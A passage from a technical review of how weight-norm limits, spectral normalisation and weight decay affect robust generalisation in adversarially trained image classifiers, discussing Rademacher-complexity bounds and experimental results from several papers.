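where each σᵢ is +1 or −1 with equal probability and E averages over these signs. For each draw of the signs, the maximum picks out the function whose losses match them best, being high where the sign is +1 and low where it is −1. Suppose all losses lie between 0 and 1. If H contains a function to match every possible pattern of signs, its complexity is 1/2. If H contains only one function, its complexity is 0, because the signs cancel on average.

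Adversarial Rademacher complexity is the same quantity with each loss replaced by its worst value within the attack budget. With probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of the training set, every network in the set then satisfies

expected robust loss ≤ robust training loss + 2R + 3√(ln(2/δ)/(2n))

With 50,000 training images and δ = 0.01, the last term is only 0.02, so the bound depends mainly on R. When R is 1/2, the middle term is 1 and the bound is useless.

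The theoretical argument for limiting the weight norm is that a smaller ball contains fewer networks, so its complexity R cannot be higher. Yin and colleagues add that R matches, up to constants, the largest gap of any function in the set. But training produces one network, and its gap may be much smaller than the largest in the ball.

### Linear classifiers and the ℓ1 norm

Yin and colleagues study attacks that can change each input coordinate by up to ε. As in the earlier linear example, such an attack lowers the margin of a linear classifier by ε‖w‖₁, where ‖w‖₁ (the ℓ1 norm) is the sum of the absolute values of the weights. Their Theorem 2 limits the ℓp norm of w to at most W, which for p = 2 gives a Euclidean ball. If R is the complexity without an attack, the complexity under attack is at least R and at most

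R + εW·d^(1−1/p)/√n

It is also at least a constant times the second term, so no better proof could remove that term.

The second term comes from the ε‖w‖₁ that the attack subtracts from every margin. The definition of complexity multiplies each margin by a random sign, so the subtractions add up to ε‖w‖₁ times a sum of n random signs, and that sum is typically about √n in size. Dividing by n leaves ε‖w‖₁/√n. In a Euclidean ball of radius W, ‖w‖₁ can be as large as W√d, when the weight is spread evenly over all d inputs. In an ℓ1 ball of radius W, it is at most W, so this term no longer depends on d.

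Comparing the two limits at the same radius makes the ℓ1 limit look better than it is, because an ℓ1 ball is much smaller than a Euclidean ball of that radius. A weight vector of Euclidean length 1 spread evenly over 784 pixels has an ℓ1 norm of 28, so an ℓ1 ball needs a radius of 28 to contain it. The attack term is then as large as under the Euclidean limit. The ℓ1 limit therefore helps only if a robust classifier can rely on a few pixels.

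The attack term can also be small in practice. Under a Euclidean limit, its size relative to R is roughly ε√d divided by the length of a typical input. For CIFAR-10 at the usual budget of 8/255, it adds less than a tenth to the complexity, which is far too little to explain the large robust gaps of neural networks.

For neural networks, Yin and colleagues limit the product of the layers' spectral norms to r. They prove that the complexity under attack is at least of order rε√(d/n), whereas an earlier bound for networks without an attacker depends only logarithmically on d. For networks with one hidden layer, an ℓ1 limit on the first layer's weights again avoids the √d factor. For this result, they measure training error with a surrogate loss, an upper bound on the attacked loss that is easier to compute.

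They tested both predictions on MNIST. In the first test, they trained linear classifiers on 1,000 randomly chosen images, with ten runs per setting, and added an ℓ1 penalty to the adversarial loss. The gap shrank as the penalty grew. It also shrank for a four-layer network trained on the full dataset and attacked with PGD.

In the second test, they removed the penalty and resized the images to 196, 784 or 3,136 pixels, adjusting the pixel values so that each image kept its Euclidean length. The gap grew with the number of pixels. However, an attacker who can change every pixel by ε can move an image by a Euclidean distance of ε√d, which is four times as far at 3,136 pixels as at 196. The attack was therefore stronger, relative to image length, on the larger images. The √d in the theorem comes from the same effect, but the experiment does not separate the effect of dimension from that of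 attack strength.

### A bound for deep networks

The usual proofs for deep networks bound the complexity one layer at a time, which relies on the training inputs being fixed. An attack makes the inputs depend on the weights, as in the convergence proofs, so two similar networks may receive different inputs, and adding a layer changes the inputs again. Earlier papers avoided this problem by studying at most two layers or by replacing the adversarial loss with a surrogate.

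Xiao and colleagues solve it with what they call an intermediate adversarial example, a single input at which both networks can be compared. Suppose that network 1 has a loss of 0.9 at its own worst input, and network 2 has a loss of 0.6 at its own. At network 1's worst input, network 2's loss can't exceed 0.6, since that is its maximum, so the two losses differ by at least 0.3 there. In general, the difference between two networks' worst-case losses is at most the difference between their ordinary losses at the worst input of the network with the higher worst-case loss.

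The rest of the proof has three steps.

1. Place a fine grid of points in each layer's ball of weights, so that every permitted network is close to one on the grid.
2. Swap in the grid weights one layer at a time, and bound how much each swap can change the output at the intermediate example. By the comparison above, this also bounds the change in the worst-case loss.
3. Count the grid points, and convert the count into a bound on complexity with a standard result called Dudley's integral.

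For a network with l layers of width at most h, whose layers have Frobenius norms of at most M₁, …, M_l, this gives a complexity of at most order

(B + ε)·h·√(l·log l)·(M₁ × M₂ × … × M_l)/√n

where B bounds the length of the inputs. This form covers Euclidean attacks. Attacks on each pixel separately add a factor of √d, unless the limit applies to the sum of absolute weights entering each neuron. As in the linear case, that advantage has a price: the products of these ℓ1-type norms were larger than the Frobenius products in the networks that Xiao and colleagues trained.

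Suppose a network has five layers, each with a limit of 4. The product of the limits is 4⁵ = 1,024. Halving every limit reduces it to 2⁵ = 32, so the bound falls by a factor of 32. Xiao and colleagues also prove a lower bound with the same product, using a linear network. The dependence on the product is therefore unavoidable in general, although the factors for width and depth may be avoidable.

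But halving the weights of a trained network does not make it generalise better. As before, rescaling the weights of a ReLU network without biases leaves its predictions unchanged. Halving all five layers only divides the margin γ by 32, where γ is the amount by which the correct class's score exceeds the next highest. For classification, the bound depends on the ratio

(‖W₁‖ × … × ‖W_l‖)/γ

which stays the same. A norm limit improves this bound only if training finds weights that achieve a given margin with smaller norms.

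### Norms and margins in trained VGG networks

Xiao and colleagues measured this ratio in 88 models. They trained VGG-11, VGG-13, VGG-16 and VGG-19, convolutional networks with 11 to 19 layers, on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. They trained for 200 epochs, mostly with a weight decay of 5 × 10⁻⁴. The attack could change each pixel value by up to 8 on a scale of 255 and used 20 steps in training and 40 in testing. They set γ to the 5th percentile of the margins on the training images, using attacked images for the adversarially trained networks.

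The ratio was consistently higher after adversarial training than after ordinary training. This was mostly because the norms were larger, with smaller margins contributing only modestly. The ratio was also higher on CIFAR-100, but robust test accuracy there was only about 20%, and Xiao and colleagues caution that this makes trends in the norms hard to study. The table gives their results for VGG-19 on CIFAR-10.

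| Training | Test condition | Training error | Test error | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Clean | 0% | 10.45% | 10.45 |
| Ordinary | Attacked | 100% | 100% | 0 |
| Adversarial | Clean | 0% | 26.34% | 26.34 |
| Adversarial | Attacked | 0.02% | 58.92% | 58.90 |

Xiao and colleagues attribute the rise in the clean gap from 10.45 to 26.34 points to larger norms, and the further rise to 58.90 to the factors in their bound that do not depend on training, including the perturbation budget ε. The second explanation is weak, because if pixel values run from 0 to 1, B + ε is only about 3% larger than B. Most of the difference between their adversarial and standard bounds comes from the width h, which enters through the proof method and does not appear in their lower bound.

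The robust generalisation gap is a poor target by itself. The ordinarily trained network in the second row of the table has no gap because it misclassifies every attacked image, in both training and testing.

The bounds are also far too large to predict the gap between training and test error. They exceed 10⁹ for the VGG networks on CIFAR-10, while the gap can't exceed 1. Halving the norm of all 19 layers of a VGG-19 without reducing its margins would divide the bound by about 524,000, which could still leave it near 1,900. Xiao and colleagues acknowledge this limitation, which also affects norm-based bounds for ordinary training. They use the bound as a guide to which factors matter, so their argument depends on whether the gap actually grows with the norms.

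### How closely norms track the gap

Xiao and colleagues describe weight norms as positively correlated with the gap between robust training and test accuracy, but they report no correlation coefficient. Most of their evidence comes from comparing ordinary and adversarial training, which differ in much more than the resulting norms.

Kim, Park and colleagues (2023), in *Fantastic Robustness Measures*, calculated Kendall's rank correlations for 1,344 CIFAR-10 models. This correlation is 1 if two quantities always rank the models in the same order and −1 if the orders are reversed. The models used three residual network architectures and varied in training method, number of attack steps, optimiser, batch size, data augmentation, extra data and early stopping. The table shows correlations with the robust generalisation gap, including averages over groups of models with the same architecture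 or a similar loss on attacked training images.

| Measure | All models | Same architecture | Similar robust training loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product of Frobenius norms | 0.18 | 0.37 | 0.11 |
| Product of spectral norms | −0.13 | 0.03 | 0.10 |
| Distance from initial weights | 0.18 | 0.32 | −0.11 |

For two models with the same architecture, the one with the larger Frobenius product has the larger gap about 68% of the time, ignoring ties. This is modest support for the theory. The spectral product, which spectral normalisation limits, is almost unrelated to the gap. When the architecture is fixed, distance from the initial weights predicts the gap nearly as well as the Frobenius product does, so the correlations give little reason to prefer centring the norm ball at zero over centring it at the initial weights, or the reverse.

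The last column suggests a different explanation for the correlation. Robust training loss has a correlation of −0.78 with the gap, so models that fit the attacked training images more closely tend to have larger gaps. Among models that fit them about equally well, the gap's correlation with the Frobenius product falls to 0.11, and its correlation with distance turns slightly negative. Large norms may therefore be mostly a by-product of fitting difficult training data. Xiao and colleagues similarly propose that networks with small norms may be unable to fit attacked examples, which pushes training towards large norms. If so, limiting the norms would reduce the gap mainly by preventing models from fitting the attacked training images.

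Kim and colleagues found that models with a smaller 10th-percentile margin on attacked training images tended to have larger gaps, as the bound predicts, with a correlation of 0.35. But models with larger average margins in predicted probability also tended to have larger gaps, with a correlation of 0.79. Dividing by the margin might therefore improve or worsen the prediction, depending on how the margin is defined.

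Studies of ordinary training also disagree about how well norms predict generalisation. *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them* (2019) reports that many norm-based measures correlate negatively with generalisation when the optimiser adds randomness. *In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization* (2020) criticises averaging such results over different settings, and reports that norm-based measures predict how a change in learning rate affects generalisation better than other measures do.

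Norms may also matter more at some stages of training than at others. Xu and Zhang (2024), in *Understanding Adversarially Robust Generalization via Weight-Curvature Index*, derive a measure that multiplies each layer's Frobenius norm by the square root of its curvature (how sharply the loss bends as that layer's weights change). They trained ResNet-18 adversarially on CIFAR-10 and found that the norm mattered more early in training. Curvature, which a norm limit does not directly control, mattered more after the learning rate dropped at epoch 100, when the robust gap typically widens.

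Xu and Zhang then adjusted the learning rate whenever their measure exceeded a threshold. Robust accuracy at the end of training was 52.98%, compared with 46.35% under the usual schedule. The best robust accuracy during training improved much less, from 53.04% to 53.80%. Adjusting the learning rate can therefore reduce the loss of robustness late in training without any limit on the norms.

### What happens when training penalises the norms

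Experiments that change weight norms directly are more informative than correlations, which can't establish what a limit would do. In *Exploring the Relationship between Architectural Design and Adversarially Robust Generalization*, Liu, Tang and colleagues (2022) added an ℓ1 penalty to the adversarial training of a ResNet on CIFAR-10. Robust accuracy improved by about two percentage points at best and was very sensitive to the penalty's strength. Clean accuracy fell as the penalty grew.

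Liu and colleagues justify the penalty with Yin and colleagues' theorem, which concerns the gap between training and test accuracy under a single type of attack. Their robust accuracy, however, is the share of test images that a network classifies correctly under all of several attacks, including types it did not face in training. The two-point gain is therefore evidence that an ℓ1 penalty can be useful, but not that it works by narrowing that gap.

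Xiao and colleagues' weight-decay experiments test the theory more directly. For VGG-16 and VGG-19, adversarial training with weight decay produced smaller norm products and smaller robust gaps than training without it. As the decay was raised from 1 × 10⁻³ to 9 × 10⁻³, the norms fell steadily and the training error rose, but the gap was smallest between about 3 × 10⁻³ and 7 × 10⁻³.

Robust test error is the sum of robust training error and the gap. If a limit on the weight norm narrows the gap by 15 points but raises robust training error by 20, robust test error rises by 5 points. At a weight decay of 6 × 10⁻³ or more, the 5th-percentile margin was negative, so the networks misclassified at least 5% of the attacked training images. At 9 × 10⁻³, training and test error were both 90%, no better than chance. This closed the gap, but test error was about 31 points higher than for the VGG-19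 in the table.

Stronger weight decay did not bring the norms down to the level of ordinary training either. The lowest value Xiao and colleagues report is 6.01 × 10¹², at a decay of 4 × 10⁻³, compared with 1.90 × 10¹² for ordinary training. These values are presumably norm products divided by the margin, since the norms alone kept falling at higher decay. Robust accuracy was best at a decay of 5 × 10⁻⁴, while the values that minimised the gap were 6 to 14 times larger.

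## Limits on layer norms in convolutional networks: two conflicting findings

A hard limit on each layer's spectral norm constrains a network more directly than weight decay does. *Generalizable Adversarial Training via Spectral Normalization* (Farnia, Zhang and Tse, 2018) added such a limit to adversarial training, and the robust test accuracy of one CIFAR-10 network rose from 50% to 62%. *Large Norms of CNN Layers Do Not Hurt Adversarial Robustness* (Liang and Huang, 2020) reported that limiting layer norms can improve clean accuracy but slightly reduce robustness, and that adversarially trained networks have layer norms at least as large as those of other networks. Both papers limit each layer's distance from the origin, but their findings conflict less than they seem to, mainly because Liang and Huang never combined a norm limit with adversarial training.

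### From layer norms to a bound on the output

Suppose an attacker moves the input by a distance of 0.5, and each of a network's three layers has a spectral norm of at most 1.6. The first layer can increase that distance to at most 0.8. ReLU never increases the distance between two signals, so the distance is at most 1.28 after the second layer and 2.05 after the third. The product of the layers' spectral norms is therefore an upper bound on the network's Lipschitz constant, the largest possible ratio of output change to input change.

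The bound can certify a prediction. If the vector of class scores moves by a distance D, the difference between any two scores changes by at most √2·D, which is 2.9 in this example. The attacker therefore cannot change the prediction if the correct class leads by more than 2.9. Small norms help only if the correct class still leads by enough.

The effect of a limit also depends on how the training program enforces it. Suppose a layer has singular values of 4, 1 and 0.5, and the limit is 2. Rescaling halves the whole matrix, giving 2, 0.5 and 0.25, while projection caps only the first value, giving 2, 1 and 0.5. Rescaling doesn't change the predictions of a ReLU network without biases, so any benefit must come from its effect on later training steps. Projection can change predictions immediately because it weakens some directions relative to others.

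The review *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026) describes a softer option, a penalty that adds the squares of the layers' spectral norms to the training loss.

### Spectral normalisation during adversarial training

Farnia and colleagues rescale. If a layer's weight matrix W has spectral norm σ, they replace it with

W / max(1, σ/β)

where β is the limit. A layer already within the limit stays the same. The original form of spectral normalisation sets every layer's norm exactly to the target, and Farnia and colleagues found that their looser version trained faster.

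In a convolutional layer, σ is harder to calculate. The layer slides a small grid of weights, the kernel, across the image, so each pixel contributes to several outputs. The layer can therefore amplify a change in one pixel by more than the kernel's norm. Farnia and colleagues estimate the true norm by power iteration. They start with a random array of the same shape as the layer's input, apply the convolution and then its transpose, and rescale the result to length 1 each time. With repetition, the array approaches the pattern that the layer amplifies most, and σ is the factor by which the layer amplifies that pattern. Because the weights change little between training steps, one iteration per step is enough if it starts from the previous result.

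An earlier method normalises only the kernel. When Farnia and colleagues used it with a limit of 1.6, the two convolutional layers of their AlexNet, an early image network, ended with true norms of 7.72 and 7.45. Together, these layers could amplify a signal about 22 times as much as the limit should have allowed. Robust validation accuracy was 55%, compared with 60% when they limited the true norm. Limiting the true norm added only about 5% to the time for adversarial training with a 15-step attack.

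They tested the limit on CIFAR-10, MNIST and SVHN (photographed house numbers), using fully connected networks and several convolutional ones. The attacks were a one-step gradient attack, a 15-step input attack, and one that penalises the squared length of the perturbation instead of fixing a budget. For the Euclidean attacks, the budget was 5% of the average image's length. For each combination, they tried four to six values of β and chose one by accuracy on 500 validation images.

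The table shows some of their results, with accuracies in per cent. The attacked rows use the 15-step attack in both training and testing.

| Network and data | Attack | Training, no limit | Test, no limit | Training, limit | Test, limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet, CIFAR-10 | None | 100 | 79 | 100 | 79 |
| AlexNet, CIFAR-10 | Euclidean | 99 | 50 | 92 | 62 |
| AlexNet, CIFAR-10 | Per pixel | 99 | 44 | 86 | 54 |
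| ResNet, CIFAR-10 | None | 100 | 80 | 100 | 83 |
| ResNet, CIFAR-10 | Euclidean | 99 | 49 | 100 | 55 |
| ResNet, CIFAR-10 | Per pixel | 98 | 44 | 72 | 53 |
| AlexNet, SVHN | Euclidean | 100 | 78 | 85 | 81 |
| Small ELU network, MNIST | Euclidean | 99 | 97 | 100 | 97 |

The limit raised robust test accuracy in 27 of the 32 combinations with adversarial training and left it unchanged, to the nearest percentage point, in the other five. A drop was unlikely because the limit was chosen by validation and the options included no limit, but this can't explain gains of ten points or more.

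The limit sometimes worked by preventing the network from fitting the attacked training images. For the ResNet under the per-pixel attack, training accuracy fell by 26 points while test accuracy rose by nine. But under the Euclidean attack, the same architecture with the limit fitted every training image and still gained six points on the test set. So the limit can lead training to a solution that generalises better, even when it doesn't reduce the fit.

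Farnia and colleagues' table gives clean accuracy only for ordinary training, where the limit never reduced it. The rows for attacks give robust accuracy, so they don't show how the limit affects the clean accuracy of an adversarially trained network.

The baseline also makes the gains look larger than they would be in practice, because the networks without a limit had no weight decay, dropout or batch normalisation. In a separate comparison on AlexNet, robust validation accuracy was 48% without regularisation, 55% with weight decay and 60% with the spectral limit, an advantage of five percentage points over weight decay. Farnia and colleagues tuned the spectral limit but report only one strength of weight decay.

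### Norm limits without adversarial training

Liang and Huang trained four convolutional networks on CIFAR-10 with weight decay, singular value clipping or their own method, norm decay. Clipping caps the singular values of each convolution, as in projection. Norm decay penalises either the largest absolute column sum or the largest absolute row sum of each layer's matrix. Both sums are much quicker to compute than the spectral norm.

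Liang and Huang tested these networks, which all had ordinary training, with AutoAttack, a standard set of strong attacks. Robust accuracy was almost zero when the attack could change each pixel value by up to 4 or 8 on a scale of 255, so they reduced this budget to 1. The table shows the percentages for clean accuracy and for robust accuracy at the reduced budget, for two of the caps they tried.

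| Network | Clean, no cap | Robust, no cap | Clean, cap 2 | Robust, cap 2 | Clean, cap 0.5 | Robust, cap 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-11 | 90.4 | 60.2 | 89.9 | 56.7 | 87.6 | 48.8 |
| ResNet-18 | 93.2 | 37.0 | 93.8 | 39.8 | 93.6 | 35.2 |
| SENet-18 | 93.1 | 35.7 | 94.2 | 37.4 | 93.8 | 30.5 |
| RegNetX-200MF | 91.8 | 34.8 | 92.4 | 28.8 | 93.9 | 27.7 |

The cap of 0.5 reduced robust accuracy in all four networks, by between 1.8 and 11.4 points, but improved clean accuracy in three. The looser cap of 2 made two networks more robust and two less robust. Norm decay could do more harm. At one setting, ResNet-18 kept a clean accuracy of 93.0% while its robust accuracy fell from 37.0% to 20.0%.

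The pattern is uneven, however. ResNet-18 had its highest robust accuracy, 44.1%, under the tightest cap, 0.1, which reduced its clean accuracy to 91.9%. When weight decay was very weak, a tenfold change in its strength changed the network's robust accuracy by seven points. These results are good evidence that smaller layer norms don't reliably make a network robust, but weaker evidence that they make it fragile.

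The caps applied to the convolutions but not to the batch normalisation layers, which also multiply signals. Liang and Huang found that the norms of the batch normalisation layers sometimes grew enormously as those of the convolutions shrank, apparently offsetting the reduction. The caps therefore did not necessarily lower the bound for the whole network.

To check whether this explained the lack of robustness, they combined norm decay with a projection that limited each batch-normalisation layer's norm to 5. The largest gain in robust accuracy was for VGG-11, from 60.2% to 64.9%. With weak norm decay, the other three networks stayed within four points of their original robust accuracy. Stronger decay often reduced it much further. At the strongest setting, robust accuracy fell to between 8% and 17% in all four networks, and clean accuracy also dropped sharply. The projection therefore helped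 little, but 5 is a loose limit, because seventeen such layers in a row could amplify a signal by a factor of 5¹⁷, or about 760 billion, unless the convolutions between them shrank it.

They also attacked a published network whose convolutions all have a spectral norm of at most 1. Its accuracy was 72.2% on clean images and 8.4% under an attack that could change each colour value by up to 8 out of 255. The best defences at the time reached about 59.5% under attacks of that size. Such an attack can move a CIFAR-10 image by a Euclidean distance of up to 1.74. Even if the whole network had a Lipschitz constant of 1, the correct class's logit would have to exceed every other logit by about 2.5 for the norm bound to guarantee the prediction.

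The finding about large norms comes from a separate experiment, in which Liang and Huang trained the same four architectures with three forms of adversarial training and no norm limit. They then measured each layer's largest absolute row sum. These norms were similar to or larger than those of the ordinarily trained networks, and much larger in SENet-18. Xiao and colleagues' norm measurements on VGG networks agree with this result. None of Liang and Huang's networks had both adversarial training and a norm limit.

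### Worst-case sensitivity and sensitivity near the data

The product of layer norms can greatly exaggerate how sensitive a network is. Suppose one layer multiplies the first coordinate of a signal by 3 and the second by 0.1, and the next layer does the reverse. Each has a spectral norm of 3, so the product is 9, but together they multiply every signal by 0.3. The product is accurate only if the direction that one layer stretches most is also the direction that the next layer stretches most. Liang and Huang construct a ReLU network in which successive layers cancel each other completely, so the output is constant even though the layer norms can be arbitrarily large.

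Even the exact Lipschitz constant can be misleading, because it is a maximum over all possible inputs. For example, a classifier might take a single input x, compute 100x clipped to between −1 and 1, and predict the class from the sign of the result. The data lie at −0.5 and 0.5, and the attacker can move them by up to 0.3. The Lipschitz constant is 100, but the output changes only within 0.01 of zero. Attacked inputs stay at least 0.2 from zero, so the attack cannot change the output.

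Reducing the slope from 100 to 2 would lower the Lipschitz constant by a factor of 50. It would also reduce the output at 0.2 from 1 to 0.4, giving a smaller margin and no extra robustness. Liang and Huang prove more generally that if every pair of inputs from different classes is more than twice the attack budget apart, some network has perfect robust accuracy and an arbitrarily large Lipschitz constant.

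Roth, Kilcher and Hofmann (2019), in *Adversarial Training is a Form of Data-dependent Operator Norm Regularization*, relate adversarial training to sensitivity near the data. They use the Jacobian J(x), the matrix describing how the class scores respond to small changes to an input x. In a ReLU network, J(x) is the product of the layers' weight matrices, with the rows for inactive units set to zero. Its spectral norm is at most the product of the layer norms and can be far smaller.

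The equivalence result covers a form of adversarial training that adds a penalty for the largest change in the scores that an attack within the budget ε can cause. The argument has three steps.

1. If the budget is so small that no ReLU unit switches on or off, the network is exactly linear around x. A perturbation δ then changes the scores by J(x)δ.
2. The largest such change is ε times the norm of J(x). For Euclidean distances, this is the spectral norm. For other attacks, it is the operator norm that matches the distances used for inputs and scores.
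3. The penalty is therefore a penalty on the norm of J(x), evaluated at the training examples.

The attack also performs the calculation used to compute this norm. Each attack step sends a perturbation forwards through the network and a gradient backwards, much as power iteration alternates between multiplying by a matrix and by its transpose. The two procedures become identical as the attack's step size tends to infinity, because every step then ends on the boundary of the allowed set.

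These conditions are stricter than those met in practice, where the attack usually maximises the classification loss and some units switch. But Roth and colleagues found that adversarially trained networks stayed close to linear across the whole training budget, so the equivalence held approximately in their experiments.

They tested the distinction on CIFAR-10 with a seven-layer convolutional network. They trained one version with a penalty on the spectral norm of each weight matrix and another with a penalty on the spectral norm of J(x) at the training images. They chose the penalty strengths so that clean accuracy would be roughly the same as after adversarial training.

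| Training | Clean accuracy | Effect on robustness |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 93.5% | Baseline |
| Adversarial, Euclidean attack | 83.6% | Large improvement |
| Penalty on J(x) at the training images | 84.6% | About the same as adversarial training |
| Penalty on each layer's spectral norm | 81.5% | Little improvement |

The layer penalty lowered clean accuracy by 12 points and barely reduced the singular values of J(x). The penalty near the data reduced them substantially, with a smaller loss of accuracy. This network also used batch normalisation, which may have offset part of the layer penalty, as in Liang and Huang's runs. Roth and colleagues, like Liang and Huang, tested the layer penalty as a replacement for adversarial training.

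### How both findings can hold

Adversarial training rewards a network for keeping its output nearly constant near the training images, whatever its layer norms, so it can produce robust networks with large norms, as Liang and Huang observed. Ordinary training does not reward this. Liang and Huang suggest that ordinary training under a tight norm limit may reduce local flatness to preserve clean accuracy.

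In Farnia and colleagues' main experiments, training on attacked images already pushes the network towards local flatness, and the norm limit makes those images harder to overfit. They also trained AlexNet on random labels, which a network can fit only by memorising, and found that the limit made those labels much harder to fit. Liang and Huang's gains in clean accuracy are consistent with this, since those gains are also on test images. A norm limit can therefore help robustness carry over to new images even if it's a poor way to create robustness.

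The findings still conflict on whether limits alone improve robustness. Farnia and colleagues found that their limit made an ordinarily trained AlexNet more robust, although adversarial training helped more, while Liang and Huang found no reliable improvement. Batch normalisation is a plausible explanation, because Farnia and colleagues left it out and their limit therefore applied to the whole network. The two groups also used different architectures and attacks. Neither group tested the same network with and without batch normalisation under the same limit and attack, which would separate these explanations.

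### Tests from 2025 and 2026

More recent papers have tested either tight norm limits without adversarial training or adversarial training with a very loose limit. The clearest example of the first kind is by Newhouse and colleagues, who trained transformers with up to 145 million parameters and limited the norm of every weight matrix after each training step.

The closest measure to clean accuracy here is the share of next tokens (words or parts of words) that the model predicts correctly on ordinary internet text. The unconstrained baseline reached 39.4%, while a model with a Lipschitz bound of 10 reached 21.2%. Matching the baseline required four times as much training text and a looser limit, which raised the bound to 10²⁶⁴. With a limit of 8 on each matrix, rescaling reached 36.2% and approximate capping of the singular values reached 36.5%, so the choice between them made little difference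 to accuracy.

A bound of 10²⁶⁴ gives no useful guarantee, but the model was far from its worst case. On one large batch of text, its largest internal signal was 160, compared with 148,480 in the baseline. Newhouse and colleagues tested robustness to attack only on the small CIFAR-10 networks, which, like the transformers, had ordinary training. On CIFAR-10, the best hard limits came within one percentage point of the clean accuracy reached with weight decay, so how much a limit reduces accuracy depends heavily on the task and the architecture.

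The effect on clean accuracy also varied between datasets in *Robust Deep Prototype Classifiers via Lipschitz Training* (2026), which uses a soft penalty. The penalty raised clean accuracy by 0.12 percentage points on MNIST and reduced it by 2.66 points on CIFAR-10. The paper compares three types of output layer, each with and without the penalty, and tests them under several attacks. None of the six variants uses adversarial training.

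*When Muon Optimizer Meets Adversarial Training* (Yan, Huang and colleagues, 2026) does include it. Muon's bounded updates, combined with weight decay of strength λ, keep each layer's spectral norm below about 1/λ, or below its initial value if that is larger. *Muon Optimizes Under Spectral Norm Constraints* (Chen, Li and Liu, 2025) shows that this combination implicitly solves an optimisation problem with a limit on the spectral norm. In the CIFAR-10 experiments, however, λ was 0.0005, so the limit was about 2,000 per layer, which is hardly a constraint compared with Farnia and colleagues' limit of 1.6.

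The table gives results for an 18-layer residual network on CIFAR-10, trained and tested with attacks that could change each pixel value by up to 8 on a scale of 0 to 255. SGD is stochastic gradient descent, the usual choice for adversarial training, and AdamW is a version of Adam with weight decay. The best checkpoint is the set of weights from the point in training when robust accuracy on validation images was highest.

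| Optimiser | Clean, best checkpoint | Robust, best checkpoint | Clean, end of training | Robust, end of training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SGD | 78.60% | 45.81% | 82.37% | 41.73% |
| Muon | 78.04% | 43.86% | 85.74% | 43.68% |
| AdamW | 65.18% | 39.64% | 69.22% | 38.63% |

At the best checkpoint, Muon's clean accuracy was about half a point lower than SGD's, and its robust accuracy about two points lower. By the end of training, Muon was ahead on both, because SGD had lost four points of robust accuracy and Muon almost none. The norm ceiling may not explain Muon's advantage, since Muon also changes the direction of every update, and Yan and colleagues note that it doesn't always produce smaller spectral norms than SGD. On ImageNet, a much larger image dataset, SGD still performed better.

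## What standard adversarial training does instead of projecting the weights

The closest thing to a norm limit in standard adversarial training is weight decay, which also produced Muon's loose norm ceiling as a by-product. Practitioners combine it with a decreasing learning rate, early stopping and sometimes weight averaging. None of these sets a maximum norm or a maximum distance from the initial weights.

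### The usual recipe

Gowal, Qin and colleagues (2020) describe a typical version of adversarial training for CIFAR-10 in *Uncovering the Limits of Adversarial Training against Norm-Bounded Adversarial Examples*. They train WRN-28-10, a residual network with 28 layers and ten times the usual width, for 200 epochs in mini-batches of 128 images. A 10-step attack changes each pixel value of the input by up to 8 on a scale of 255. Stochastic gradient descent with momentum then updates the weights, with a weight decay of 5 × 10⁻⁴. They project the attacked inputs but not the weights. The learning rate starts at 0.1 and falls by a factor of ten halfway through training and again three-quarters of the way through. During training they measure robust accuracy on 1,024 validation images and keep the weights that score best.

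*Bag of Tricks for Adversarial Training* (Pang, Yang and colleagues, 2020) compares the settings of 21 published methods. Every method used weight decay, four at 1 × 10⁻⁴, nine at 2 × 10⁻⁴ and eight at 5 × 10⁻⁴. All of them lowered the learning rate during training, but only two stopped training early. The paper does not list weight projection among the settings.

Later work often inherits these choices through shared code. *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (Wei, Guo and Wang, 2025) follows the implementation of Pang and colleagues, who built on code from a study of overfitting by Rice, Wong and Kolter. Yan and colleagues' 2026 comparison of optimisers also relied on weight decay. These papers are good evidence about a widely copied recipe, but they can't rule out a weight constraint in some of the leading models of 2025 and 2026.

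### Controlled tests of weight decay

Gowal et al. and Pang et al. each ran experiments that varied only the strength of weight decay. The table shows their CIFAR-10 results in per cent, for attacks that could change each pixel value by up to 8 out of 255. Gowal et al. trained WRN-28-10 and tested it with AutoAttack and a second strong attack. Pang et al. trained the slightly deeper WRN-34-10 and tested it with AutoAttack alone.

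| Weight decay | Clean, Gowal et al. | Robust, Gowal et al. | Clean, Pang et al. | Robust, Pang et al. |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 78.69 | 45.74 | – | – |
| 5 × 10⁻⁵ | 84.95 | 49.34 | – | – |
| 1 × 10⁻⁴ | 85.04 | 50.72 | 85.87 | 46.43 |
| 2 × 10⁻⁴ | – | – | 86.14 | 48.72 |
| 5 × 10⁻⁴ | 84.85 | 50.80 | 86.07 | 52.19 |
| 1 × 10⁻³ | 85.16 | 50.44 | – | – |
| 5 × 10⁻³ | 79.47 | 47.61 | – | – |

Without weight decay, Gowal and colleagues' network lost five points of robust accuracy and six of clean accuracy. Weight decay still helped after they added 500,000 unlabelled images to the training data: robust accuracy was 58.41% with the usual decay and 53.58% without it. The strength of the decay hardly mattered between 1 × 10⁻⁴ and 1 × 10⁻³. Robust accuracy varied by less than 0.4 points across this range, compared with about 0.2 points between runs at the standard setting.

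Pang and colleagues found much greater sensitivity. Raising the decay from 1 × 10⁻⁴ to 5 × 10⁻⁴ improved robust accuracy by almost six points and left clean accuracy nearly unchanged. Their learning rate stayed high until epoch 100 of 110, and networks with weak decay had begun to overfit by then. To test whether the schedule caused the difference, they lowered the learning rate at epoch 40 for the weaker settings. Clean accuracy then matched the stronger setting's, but robust accuracy was still worse. The schedule therefore explains at most part of the disagreement with Gowal and colleagues, and the two groups' networks and software also differed.

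Pang and colleagues retrained TRADES, a variant of adversarial training that penalises differences between a network's predictions on clean and attacked inputs. On WRN-34-20, raising the weight decay from 2 × 10⁻⁴ to 5 × 10⁻⁴ increased robust accuracy from 50.59% to 54.39% and clean accuracy from 85.48% to 86.43%. The retrained models beat the best published results on the AutoAttack benchmark at the time. A test of weight projection is therefore informative only if the unprojected baseline has well-tuned weight decay, because a gain of three or four points could otherwise come from a poorly tuned baseline.

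The right strength of weight decay also depends on the network's activation function. Pang and colleagues had to reduce the decay to 5 × 10⁻⁵ when they replaced ReLU with ELU, SELU or tanh, because the usual value made performance much worse.

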